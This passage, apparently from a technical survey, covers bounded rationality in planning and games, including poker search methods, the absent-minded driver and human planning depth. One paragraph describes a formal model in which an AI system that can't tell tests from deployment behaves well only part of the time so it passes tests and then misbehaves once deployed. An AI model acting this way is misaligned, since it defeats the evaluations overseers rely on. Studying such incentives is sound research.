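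|S|, |A| and |Π| are the numbers of states, actions and policies that could be optimal. The term −x rewards a longer horizon, and 2x²s penalises it when data are scarce. If we hold |Π| at its maximum, the bound is lowest at x = 1/(4s), so four times as much data doubles the best horizon. With ten states, two actions, γ_eval = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the best effective horizon is about three steps for n = 1,000 and six for n = 4,000. But the bound at n = 1,000 is 8.5R, when no policy can lose more than 10R. It explains the direction of the effect and is too loose for choosing a horizon in practice.

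Experiments showed the effect with far less data. Jiang and his co-authors generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, set γ_eval to 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 records of ten steps each. The best planning discount factor was on average well below 0.99 and rose with the amount of data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported the same pattern and found that the number of possibly optimal policies grows gradually with γ, so changing γ is a useful way to control that number. The random problems probably favour short horizons, since each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states and its effects soon fade. Short horizons would do worse on a problem whose only reward comes at the end.

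An agent that knows the rules perfectly can have the same problem if it can't examine every possible future. Jiang and colleagues tested a search method that samples possible futures from an accurate model of a large POMDP. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples per decision, an intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. A short horizon can therefore be the best use of a bounded agent's computation, even without counting the time it saves.

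### Merging states and grouping actions

After ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma there are 4^10, or about a million, possible histories. Against tit-for-tat, the agent can merge them into two states according to its own last move, and it loses nothing. Two histories can share a state if every action has the same expected payoff after both and leads to each of the merged states with the same probability. Merging the last two states as well would produce the fixed-probability model of the opponent, which makes the agent always defect and earn 14 instead of 30. The first merge removes almost a million distinctions at no cost, while the second removes a single distinction and costs more than half of the payoff. (Some merges also make an agent forget things it once knew, which causes further problems.)

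An agent can also plan with multi-step actions, which reinforcement learning researchers call options. The value of an option that lasts k steps is the discounted reward collected along the way plus γ^k times the value of the state where it ends, where γ is the discount factor. An agent that chooses among five actions at each step has about 95 trillion possible 20-step sequences, but only 3,125 if it chooses among five options that each last four steps.

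Grouping rounds into a single choice rules out some courses of action. Suppose an agent facing tit-for-tat can choose only between cooperating twice and defecting twice. Looking one choice ahead, it compares 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 with 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 and defects. It considers the same two rounds as the agent that cooperated, but it can't plan to cooperate first and then defect, which is the plan that made cooperation look attractive. Looking two choices ahead, it cooperates, because the best plan that starts with cooperation is worth 10.5 and the best that starts with defection is worth 8.1.

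Subgoals reduce the search in another way. To find a 20-step route with three choices at each step, a planner may have to examine about 3.5 billion routes. If it has a subgoal at the halfway point, it can search for two ten-step routes instead, examining at most 118,098 in all. If the subgoal isn't on the best route, the planner takes a detour without learning how much longer it is.

### Committing to part of a plan

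People who adopt a subgoal usually keep it for a while. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that such commitments are essential to how people with limited minds reason. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, sets out Bratman's view and asks whether game theory needs it. On this view, an intention is more stable than a desire and limits later deliberation to options compatible with it. Plans are also incomplete. Someone can decide to do a doctorate and choose a topic and supervisor later.

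Roy argues that none of this would matter to an ideal agent. A game-theoretic strategy specifies an action for every situation, including those the strategy itself rules out, and an ideal agent can work out the whole strategy without effort. A bounded agent must first construct a manageable decision problem, and its existing plans help by removing options. Standard game theory starts after this step, with the list of options already complete.

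In *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that agents should choose actions by choosing plans that contain them, but that realistic agents can't aim to find optimal plans. They also can't simply pick the plan with the highest expected value. A weekend plan may be worth more than a Saturday plan only because it covers more time, and the Saturday plan leaves Sunday free for something better. Under his alternative, "locally global" planning, the agent keeps one overall plan and changes part of it whenever it finds an improvement.

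The agent still has to decide when to stop looking for improvements. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) describes a method that compares the expected value of more deliberation with that of acting now. Suppose another minute of thought has a 20% chance of improving a plan by 3, but the delay lowers the plan's value by 0.5. The expected gain of 0.6 is larger than the loss, so the agent should keep thinking. If the chance falls to 10%, the expected gain is only 0.3, and the agent should act. Estimating those chances also takes thought, so the method helps only if the agent can make a rough estimate quickly.

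In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that sticks to its two-round plan earns less than one that replans, because the plan ends with a mistake. Sticking to a plan makes more sense when thinking takes a lot of time or computation, or when other people rely on the plan. Roy notes that plans help people coordinate, and an agent that keeps to its plans is easier for others to predict.

### Positions without a value

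In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so a program can stop its search at any position and estimate what that position is worth if both sides play well from there. How the players reached it makes almost no difference. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show that this method fails when players hide information. Their example is rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes whenever either player chooses scissors. The table gives player 1's payoff, with player 1's move on the left.

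| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2. Suppose player 1 moves first but keeps the move secret, and plans by searching one move deep. The search has three leaves, one for each move. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, rock earns −1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0, and paper and scissors also earn 0. Since every leaf is worth zero, the search gives no reason to prefer the equilibrium strategy to always choosing scissors, which loses 2 per round to an opponent who notices.

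The leaf values are correct for the equilibrium, but they change when player 1 changes its strategy. If player 1 chooses rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.4 and scissors with 0.1, player 2's best response is always paper. The leaves are then worth −1, 0 and 2. The position "player 1 has chosen rock" has no fixed value, because it depends on how often player 1 chooses rock. The same is true in poker, where a bet with a strong hand earns more if the player sometimes bets with a weak one, since an opponent who never sees a bluff will fold.

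### Letting the opponent choose at the edge of the search

Brown and his co-authors fix the search by letting the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game at the point where the search stops. Each leaf stores a value for each of these strategies. In the example, player 2's strategies are rock, paper and scissors, so each leaf stores the three numbers in its row of the table. Player 1 then picks the mixture with the highest worst-case expected value, which is to play rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2.

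Player 2 has to make the same choice at all the leaves it can't tell apart. If it could choose separately at each leaf, it would always win, and the leaves would be worth −1, −2 and −2 to player 1. Player 1 would then conclude that it should always play rock.

A solution is sure to be part of an equilibrium only if the opponent has enough strategies to choose from. If player 2 could choose only the equilibrium mixture or rock, for example, playing paper every time would look safe. Brown and colleagues build the set of strategies by starting with a rough equilibrium of the whole game, called a blueprint, and adding the opponent's best response each time they solve the shortened game, much as double oracle does. Fewer than ten strategies worked well in poker, partly because the opponent can choose a different strategy in each situation it can distinguish. With ten strategies and 100 such situations,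 it has 10^100 combinations.

A search that starts in the middle of a game needs a further safeguard. If the new strategy made some hand worth more to the opponent than the original strategy did, the opponent could profit by changing its earlier play to reach this point with that hand. The planner therefore requires that no hand become more valuable to the opponent.

DeepStack, an earlier poker program, instead estimated values for combinations of the players' beliefs, meaning the probabilities that each player assigns to the other's possible cards. Planners for POMDPs similarly use the belief in place of the hidden state. Each combination has a well-defined value, and the planner needs no blueprint. But DeepStack's value function takes more than 2,000 numbers as input and returns more than 1,000, while a network that Brown and colleagues trained takes 34 and returns 4. Preparing DeepStack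 also took over a million core hours, compared with fewer than 1,000 for their program.

Researchers have since let both players choose how to continue, which *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes as storing a matrix of values at each leaf. According to *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019), search with such choices is proven to lead to an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games, but it also works in practice beyond them.

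### Poker with fewer hands and bets

The blueprint comes from a coarser version of the game. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of poker that most researchers use, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Programmers merge similar hands and allow only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot and the whole pot. They then solve the smaller game with a method such as counterfactual regret minimisation.

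An opponent can still bet an amount that the smaller game leaves out, and programs used to round it to a nearby size. Suppose the pot holds 100 and the opponent bets 75 on the last round. Calling risks 75 to win 175, so it pays if the caller's chance of winning is above 30%. A program that rounds the bet up to 100 calls only when its chance is above 33%, so it folds some hands it should play. If it rounds down to 50, it calls with any chance above 25% and plays some hands it should fold. An opponent can choose bets that make these errors as costly as possible.

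A program that uses depth-limited search can instead solve a new, short game that includes the opponent's actual bet. Brown and colleagues tested this on a bet of three quarters of the pot, in a smaller version of hold'em where they could measure exploitability. When each leaf had a single value, the search was more exploitable than simple rounding. With 16 values per leaf, it did almost as well as if the original abstraction had included the bet. Solving to the end of the game would have made the problem about 10,000 times larger.

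They also built Modicum, a program for the full game, and matched it against two earlier champions. The results are in thousandths of a big blind (the initial forced bet) per hand, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Modicum's method | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per leaf | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values per leaf | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

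Most of the improvement against Baby Tartanian8 came from searching at all, even with leaf values that are wrong in principle. Adding the extra leaf values turned a narrow loss into a narrow win. Against Slumbot, the intervals for the two kinds of search overlap, so the matches are weak evidence about the effect of the extra values. The exploitability test is stronger evidence that they help, because neither champion searched for weaknesses in Modicum's play. Modicum's preparation took 700 core hours, while Baby Tartanian8's took about two million.

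### When every player has limited foresight

Poker programs use short searches to approximate an equilibrium between players with unlimited foresight. The economist Philippe Jehiel instead defined an equilibrium for players whose foresight is limited. Each player forecasts only a certain number of coming moves, including its own, and chooses the action that is best over those moves. In equilibrium, the forecasts are correct for the moves they cover.

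Correct forecasts can make cooperation harder. Suppose both players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma follow the grim strategy, with γ = 0.9, and each looks two rounds ahead. A player that cooperates correctly expects to cooperate again in the next round, for a total of 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7. If it defects, both players will defect in the next round, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9. It therefore defects, so mutual grim play isn't an equilibrium. The two-round planner cooperated with tit-for-tat only because it wrongly expected to defect in the following round. With three rounds of foresight, cooperating yields 8.1 and defecting yields 6.7, so cooperation is stable.

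Cooperation can unravel from a known last round even when players plan only a short way ahead. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in the tenth round. If they correctly forecast each other's move in each particular round, they know in the ninth that their choices won't affect the tenth, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. These players earn 10 points each. Two planners that look two rounds ahead without discounting, and mistake each other for tit-for-tat players, cooperate for nine rounds, defect in the last and earn 28 points each.

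A player who looks further ahead can also exploit one who doesn't, for example by offering a deal that brings the other player gains for two rounds and a far larger loss in the third.

### How far ahead people plan

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, measured how far ahead people plan in a two-player game like tic-tac-toe, where the goal is to get four pieces in a row on a 4 × 9 board. They fitted a search model to each person's moves. The model scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and explores the most promising continuations first. It discards moves with low scores, adds random noise to its scores, and sometimes leaves out a feature. The researchers define planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the search tree. This counts both players' moves, so a depth of six means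 three moves by each.

The model fitted best with planning depths of about four to six moves. Over five sessions, the estimated depth of 30 participants rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the chess Elo scale. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

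Participants given 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move planned further ahead when they had more time, but they played no better. The model suggests that they also overlooked more features at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

The increase in planning depth with expertise is better established than the estimated depth. Participants' own accounts and earlier studies suggest shallower planning than the model estimates. The model stops searching at random times, so it often continues after its choice has settled, while people tend to stop sooner. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule for stopping early, the estimated depth fell but still increased with expertise. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* avoids part of this difficulty by using puzzles that need a known amount of planning. Participants trace a path that collects every gem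 on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles can be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others require planning for as many as eight gems.

People playing a game for the first time seem to look ahead much less. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 participants play each other at tic-tac-toe and 40 unfamiliar variants of it, with no one playing the same game twice. A model that looked one step ahead predicted their 9,892 moves better than an expert model that searched about five moves deep. In 37 of the 41 games, it predicted moves better than both the expert model and a model that moved at random.

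The one-step model gives a position a higher score if the last move extended the player's own line or blocked the opponent's. It therefore accounts for the opponent in the leaf value, without searching the opponent's replies. The expert model also scores positions differently, so the comparison of moves doesn't isolate the effect of depth. In a separate experiment, in which participants predicted the outcomes of games before playing them, Collins and colleagues found that deeper search alone worsened the model's fit. Late in a game, deeper models predicted people's moves about as well as the one-step model did.

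## When limited memory turns one agent into several players

An agent that merges similar situations to save memory may forget things it once knew, including its own actions. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. The agent's later choices can't depend on what it has forgotten, so its choices at different times have to be coordinated as if they were made by separate players who can't talk to each other.

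Rubinstein gives the example of a person who chooses a password, either L or R, and later has to repeat it after forgetting which one they chose. The payoff is 1 for choosing L both times, 2 for choosing R both times, and 0 for a mismatch. The best plan is to choose R both times. But someone who expects to enter L later should choose L now, and someone who believes they chose L earlier should enter L again. Choosing L twice is therefore an equilibrium between the person's earlier and later selves, just as hunting hares is for two hunters who would do better to hunt a stag together. A person who could remember their choice would choose R, knowing that they would repeat it.

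### The absent-minded driver

Some agents can't tell how many choices they have already made. Game theorists call this absentmindedness. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who has to leave a highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and a driver who reaches one can't remember whether it is the first. They add that this needn't be a failure of memory, since a driver might remember every intersection and still be unable to work out that the current one is the seventeenth.

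A driver who always turns off gets 0, and one who always drives on gets 1. If the driver instead drives on with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The gain from randomising depends on absentmindedness. Isbell proved in 1957 that a single agent who never loses count in this way can always do as well with a deterministic plan.

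A driver who could count exits would earn 4. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) calls the gain from perfect memory the value of recall and notes that it can be unbounded. For example, suppose home is at the last of ten exits and every other outcome is worth nothing. The best plan is to drive on with probability 0.9 at each exit, which gets the driver home less than 4% of the time. With a hundred exits, the best plan succeeds less than 0.4% of the time.

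The puzzle arises when a driver who can't randomise and has planned to drive on reaches an exit and reconsiders. They think they are equally likely to be at either exit, so turning off is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while driving on is worth 1. They now want to abandon the plan, although their preferences are the same and they always knew they would reach an exit. But a driver who turns off at exits only ever reaches the first one, where turning off is worth nothing.

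Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. With p = 2/3, the driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so 1/(1 + 2/3) = 60% of the exits they reach are first exits. If they switch to driving on with probability q for the rest of the trip, they expect

0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4[4(1 − q) + q]

This is highest at q = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan.

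### What the driver can change at an exit

That calculation assumes that a change of plan applies to the current exit and any later one, but not to any the driver has already passed. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe two other assumptions, both of which remove the conflict.

Under causal decision theory, the driver's choice affects only the present exit, and they follow the original plan at the other. Turning off is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 1 at the second exit. At the first it is worth 2, because the driver will then turn off at the second exit with probability 1/3 and reach the motel with probability 2/3. Driving on is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 on average, the same as turning off, so the driver gains nothing by changing the plan.

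Under evidential decision theory, the driver treats the choice as evidence of what they do whenever they are in the same situation, so changing the probability of driving on changes it at both exits. The driver also assigns probabilities to whole trips instead of individual exits. Every trip includes at least one exit, so reaching an exit doesn't rule out any trip. The value of driving on with probability q is therefore again 4q − 3q², and the best choice is still q = 2/3.

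The causal driver values the plan at 1.6 rather than the other approach's 4/3 because he assigns probabilities by counting each exit he reaches. A trip that reaches the second exit therefore counts twice, and only those trips have a nonzero payoff.

Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox, because a driver at one exit can choose only the action at that exit. Rubinstein doubts that any principle of rationality justifies this assumption. People can often decide now what they will do later. If they couldn't, nothing would distinguish choosing L twice from choosing R twice, which is the better plan.

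In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein compare other theorists' solutions. Most lead to p = 2/3, though for different reasons. Gilboa, for instance, models the driver as two agents, each equally likely to reach the first exit. This game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always turns off and the other always drives on, for an average payoff of 2. A single driver could follow that plan only by telling the exits apart.

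Lipman describes an approach that leads to p = 4/9 instead. This is the only plan a driver would always keep when free to change it for the rest of the trip, but it earns only 1.19 on average. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the standard description of the problem leaves out what the driver can control, so it can't determine a single answer.

### How hard it is to find a good plan

An agent with perfect recall can find its best plan in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. For a forgetful agent, the value of a plan is a polynomial in the probabilities of its actions, like 4p − 3p² for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial can also be turned into a forgetful agent's decision problem. Finding a forgetful agent's best plan is NP-hard, even without absentmindedness, in trees only four moves deep with two actions per decision.

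The causal solutions, or causal equilibria, are easier to find. Tewolde et al. prove that they are exactly the plans that satisfy the usual first-order conditions for a maximum, meaning no slight shift in the probabilities for one decision raises the plan's value at a positive rate. An agent can therefore look for them by repeatedly making small improvements to its plan.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to several players. The table shows the complexity of finding approximate solutions to high precision. PLS covers searches for a local optimum through successive improvements, and CLS is the overlap of PLS and PPAD.

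| Solution | One forgetful agent | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, or Nash equilibrium | NP-complete to tell whether a plan reaches a given value | Complete for NP^NP to tell whether one exists |
| Evidential equilibrium | PLS-complete to find, if the number of actions per decision is fixed | Complete for NP^NP to tell whether one exists |
| Causal equilibrium | CLS-complete to find | PPAD-complete to find |

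A penalty shoot-out shows why a Nash equilibrium may not exist when a player forgets an earlier choice. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, but by then has forgotten the first choice. The shooter scores only if both choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. Scoring earns the shooter 3 and anything else earns −1, while the goalkeeper gets the opposite. If the shooter favours one side, the goalkeeper will dive that way, and the shooter would then do better to switch. If everyone chooses sides at random, the shooter's choices match only half the time and the average payoff is 0. The shooter could then earn an average of 1 by always choosing left, so this isn't an equilibrium either. A shooter who could remember a single coin toss would use it to choose the same side twice, which guarantees an average of 1.

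Causal equilibria always exist, and Tewolde and colleagues ask whether causal reasoning therefore suits agents with limited computation. It may, but such an agent can end up with a poor plan. The best plan always passes the evidential test, and any plan that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one, but neither implication holds in reverse. For example, choosing L twice passes both tests, and would still pass them if choosing R twice paid a million.

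Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, consider an AI system that can't tell tests from real use and doesn't remember earlier tests. In one example, the tester runs up to two tests before deployment, each with probability 4/5. Once deployed, the system gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If it misbehaves in a test, it gets nothing. A system that behaves well with probability g each time expects

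(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g)

The first factor is the probability that the system reaches deployment. The best choice is to behave well about 55% of the time (g ≈ 0.55), which is worth 2.4. But always misbehaving (g = 0), which is worth 2, is also a causal equilibrium. If the system otherwise always misbehaves, behaving well once might get it past a test but might also give up a chance to misbehave in deployment, and on average it loses slightly. A search by small improvements that starts with g below about 0.02 therefore ends at always misbehaving.

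The researchers compared several methods on 61 problems of this and other kinds. Gurobi, a commercial program, guarantees the best plan if it finishes, but it finished on only 28% of them. A version of regret matching converged on 90% and matched the best value found by any method on 70%. Ordinary gradient descent converged on 72% and matched the best value on 44%. AMSGrad, a more elaborate gradient method, converged on 98% but matched the best value on 61%. The researchers had tried 27 settings of AMSGrad for each problem, while regret matching has no settings to tune. They also constructed a problem on which the regret-matching and gradient-descent methods all end arbitrarily far below the best plan.

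### Poker programs that forget on purpose

Poker programs forget earlier information so that they can represent their current hand in more detail. Suppose a program sorts its hands into ten classes in each of four betting rounds. If it remembers every class, it has to distinguish 10,000 sequences in the last round. If it forgets the earlier classes, it can use the same memory to sort its current hand into 10,000 classes. Tewolde and colleagues report that this kind of abstraction was a key component of the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em.

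Counterfactual regret minimisation loses its general guarantee when memory is limited, because minimising regret separately in each situation may no longer minimise it for the whole game. In the password example, a person who always chooses L has no regret about either choice, because changing just one would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. Yet they would have earned 2 by changing both.

Averaging past strategies can fail too. If the person chose L twice in half of the rounds and R twice in the others, they earned 1.5 on average. But if they now make each choice independently, picking L or R with equal probability, the two choices match only half the time, and they earn 0.75 on average.

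Solving a two-player zero-sum game becomes NP-hard when one player has imperfect recall, but some kinds of forgetting make the problem easier than others. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) describes games with "A-loss recall", in which all the lost information can be traced to players forgetting their own past actions. These games can be solved in polynomial time, and the paper identifies a larger class that can be too. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that players always know how many actions have been taken, which rules out cases like the absent-minded driver.

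Poker abstractions are also designed to resemble a game in which no player forgets. This resemblance may help explain why the programs play so well without a general guarantee.

### Preferences that change

An agent with perfect memory can also act like several players if its preferences change over time. Rubinstein credits Strotz (1956) with the idea of treating such an agent as a series of selves. Each self controls only its own choice and takes the later selves' behaviour as given.

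Discounting by a constant factor γ doesn't cause this problem, because the relative weight of two future rewards stays the same as they approach. That relative weight changes if the present gets extra weight. Suppose a person has to do a job that takes 4 units of effort on Monday, 6 on Tuesday or 9 on Wednesday, and always counts future effort at half its size. On Monday, waiting until Tuesday looks best, because Tuesday's effort counts as only 3. On Tuesday, doing the job counts as 6 and waiting until Wednesday counts as only 4.5, so the person puts it off again and ends up spending 9. Someone who foresaw on Monday that they would put it off again on Tuesday would do the job at once, since 4 is less than the 4.5 that Wednesday's effort counts as.

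The absent-minded driver's selves all want to get home but lack information, so a note left at the first exit would solve the problem. A note wouldn't help the person with the job, who remembers Monday's plan on Tuesday but no longer wants to follow it. They would need a way to commit themselves, such as a penalty for missing Tuesday's deadline. A forgetful agent's best plan is always an equilibrium among its selves, but Monday's preferred plan is not an equilibrium, because the person will abandon it on Tuesday.

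A short planning horizon can cause similar reversals. The agent that looked two rounds ahead against tit-for-tat kept putting off its planned defection because it was maximising a different sum of rewards in each round, even though it had forgotten nothing. Changing its plan made that agent better off, whereas the person who kept putting off the job ended up with a loss of 9 instead of 4.

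## How to test which model fits behaviour

The person who kept putting off the job counted future effort at half its size. Someone who counted all effort equally, but expected each later day's work to be half as hard as it really was, would have made the same choices. An observer can't distinguish these two people by their choices alone, because a decision-theoretic model has two adjustable parts, the utilities and the beliefs, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. In games, the observer can also adjust the players' beliefs about each other, which gives even more ways to fit the same choices.

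### Beliefs that fit almost any choice

An action is strictly dominated if some other action, or some mixture of other actions, earns more whatever the other player does. In a finite two-player game, every action that isn't strictly dominated is a best response to some belief about the other player. An observer who can attribute any belief to a player can therefore explain any choice except a strictly dominated one as maximising expected utility.

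Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had students play a series of games once each for money. In one game, the column player chooses L, H or S. L pays 90 cents if the row player also chooses L, H pays 180 if the row player also chooses H, and both pay nothing otherwise. S always pays 40. S is dominated because tossing a coin between L and H earns at least 45 on average, though S may look sensible to someone with no idea what the row player will do. A player who prefers S to L must think the row player chooses L with a probability below 44%, but preferring S to H requires a probability above 78%, so no single belief makes S the best choice. If S paid 65, it would be the best choice for someone who put the probability of L at two thirds.

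An equilibrium model has less freedom, because each player's beliefs must match what the others actually do. It can therefore fail where the decision-theoretic model succeeds. In another of the games, the column player has four choices with these payoffs in cents:

| Column player's choice | Row player chooses Top | Row player chooses Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 50 | −250 |
| Middle | 45 | −100 |
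| Third option | 30 | 30 |
| Right | −250 | 40 |

The third option is not part of any Nash equilibrium, yet 68% of column players chose it. It is the best choice for any column player who thinks the probability that the row player chooses Top is between about 3% and 90%. Since 68% of row players chose Top, the third option was also the most profitable. It earned 30, while the other options would have lost money on average: 1 for Middle, 46 for Left and 157 for Right. When Goeree and Holt added 300 to every payoff so that nobody could lose money, 64% still chose the third option, so loss aversion does not explain the result.

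The decision-theoretic model fits the choice made in this game, but it would also have fit any of the other three, because each is a best response to some belief.

When a game has several equilibria, an equilibrium model can fit results that it did not predict. Suppose two players each choose an effort between 110 and 170, and each receives the smaller of the two efforts minus c times their own. If c is between 0 and 1, any effort is an equilibrium as long as both players choose it. Most of Goeree and Holt's subjects chose efforts near the top of the range when c was 0.1, and most chose the lowest effort when c was 0.9. Both results are close to an equilibrium, but the theory predicted neither. A simple calculation about beliefs does better. Raising effort by one unit increases a player's expected payoff if the probability that the other player's effort is at least the new level exceeds c,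 so a player needs to be just over 10% sure of this in the first case and over 90% sure in the second.

### Asymmetric matching pennies

A sharper test is to change something for which the two models predict different effects. Goeree and Holt did this with matching pennies, using the payoffs below in cents. The row player's payoff comes first, and v is the number the experimenters changed.

| | Left | Right |
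|---|---|---|
| Top | v, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In equilibrium, both players must randomise, and a player randomises only if both actions have the same expected payoff. Let p be the probability of Top. The column player expects 40p + 80(1 − p) from Left and 80p + 40(1 − p) from Right, which are equal only at p = 1/2. Since v doesn't appear in either expression, the row player should choose Top half the time whatever v is. Let q be the probability of Left. The row player expects vq + 40(1 − q) from Top and 40q + 80(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q = 40/v. Changing v, the row player's payoff when the players choose Top and Left, should therefore change only the column player's behaviour.

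A decision-theoretic model with a fixed forecast predicts the reverse. A row player who expects Left and Right to be equally likely should switch to Top as soon as v rises above 80. The column player's payoffs and forecast stay the same, so that player has no reason to change their choice.

| v | Top in equilibrium | Top observed | Left in equilibrium | Left observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
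| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The row players responded strongly to their own payoff. If 25 row players each chose by tossing a coin, the chance of 24 or more choosing Top would be less than one in a million. The column players, however, came close to the equilibrium frequencies. Someone who looked only at the column players would have concluded that equilibrium describes people well, while the row players' choices alone would have favoured the fixed forecast.

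At v = 320, most players in both roles chose the best response to how the other side actually played. For row players, Top earned 84.8 on average and Bottom 73.6. For column players, Right earned 78.4 and Left 41.6. But the pattern isn't an equilibrium, because if every column player had chosen Right, the row players would have done better with Bottom.

Two models from earlier sections predict changes in the observed direction. In a level-k model where level 0 chooses at random, row players at levels 1 and 2 choose Top, and column players at levels 2 and 3 anticipate this and choose Right. A quantal response equilibrium also raises the share of Top above one half, because players are less likely to make errors that give up a chance of 320. But if both players have the same α and care only about money, that share can't exceed about 85% at any α, which is below the 96% observed.

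Experience doesn't remove the effect. Goeree and Holt cite a study of a similar game in which row players still chose Top considerably more than half the time after as many as 50 rounds.

### Measuring beliefs

The row player's choices could also reveal what they believe. Suppose an experimenter lowers v in steps without telling the column player. The row player should switch from Top to Bottom when v falls below 40/q, so someone who switches at 160 believes that the column player chooses Left a quarter of the time. The experimenter can then use that belief to predict the same person's choice in a game with different payoffs for the row player, and the prediction can be wrong. The change must be kept from the column player because a row player who thought the column player knew about it might revise their belief about how often the column player chooses Left.

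Experimenters can also ask subjects what they expect their opponents to do. Wang (2015) did this for centipede games, in which two players take turns to end the game or let it continue. In the usual version, the total payoff grows as long as they continue, but a first player who reasons backwards from the last turn would stop at once. Subjects maximised their expected payoffs, given their stated beliefs, less often in this version than in one where the total was constant. They were also less likely to expect their opponents to maximise their own payoffs. Some of the departure from equilibrium therefore came from beliefs and some from choices that did not fit those beliefs. Some subjects may have cared about the total as well as their own share, but experimenters can't tell this from stated beliefs alone.

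*Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) estimates people's own preferences and their beliefs about others' preferences together. This requires data in which preferences and beliefs have separate effects on behaviour, for example from games that change one player's payoffs at a time.

### Changing the payoffs, the influence or the horizon

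Changing the other player's payoffs shows whether an agent takes them into account. In one of Goeree and Holt's games, the first player chooses between a safe and a risky action. If the first player takes the risk, the second player can either cooperate, which is best for both, or punish both. When punishing was expensive, most first players took the risk and nobody punished them. When it cost the second player only 2 cents, with everything else unchanged, a majority of first players chose the safe action.

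If the first players had ignored the second player's payoffs, they would have had no reason to respond to this change. They also didn't assume that the second player was perfectly rational and cared only about money, since such a player would not give up even 2 cents. They behaved as if they expected mistakes or spite to be more common when these cost the second player less.

The same idea can distinguish models that treat errors differently. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount from 180 to 300 cents. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named the higher one pays R cents to the other. For any R above 1, each player wants to name slightly less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 180. With R = 180, nearly 80% of Goeree and Holt's subjects chose 180. With R = 5, about the same share chose 300. If the other player names 300, naming 300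 instead of 299 loses 4 cents when R = 5 and 179 cents when R = 180. The size of this loss affects the quantal response equilibrium but not the Nash equilibrium.

An experimenter can test whether a person takes their influence on another player into account by removing that influence. Suppose a person is cooperating with a tit-for-tat player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the experimenter announces that the opponent's remaining moves come from a recording. Someone who was cooperating to keep the opponent cooperating should start to defect, but someone who cooperates out of habit or kindness may not. The test shows whether the person's forecast of the opponent's moves depends on their own actions. It doesn't show that they have a game-theoretic model, because a single-agent model of tit-for-tat also includes that dependence.

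A related design changes how actions are rewarded. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi use this design in a repeated competitive game to test whether players learn from past rewards or form beliefs about their opponent.

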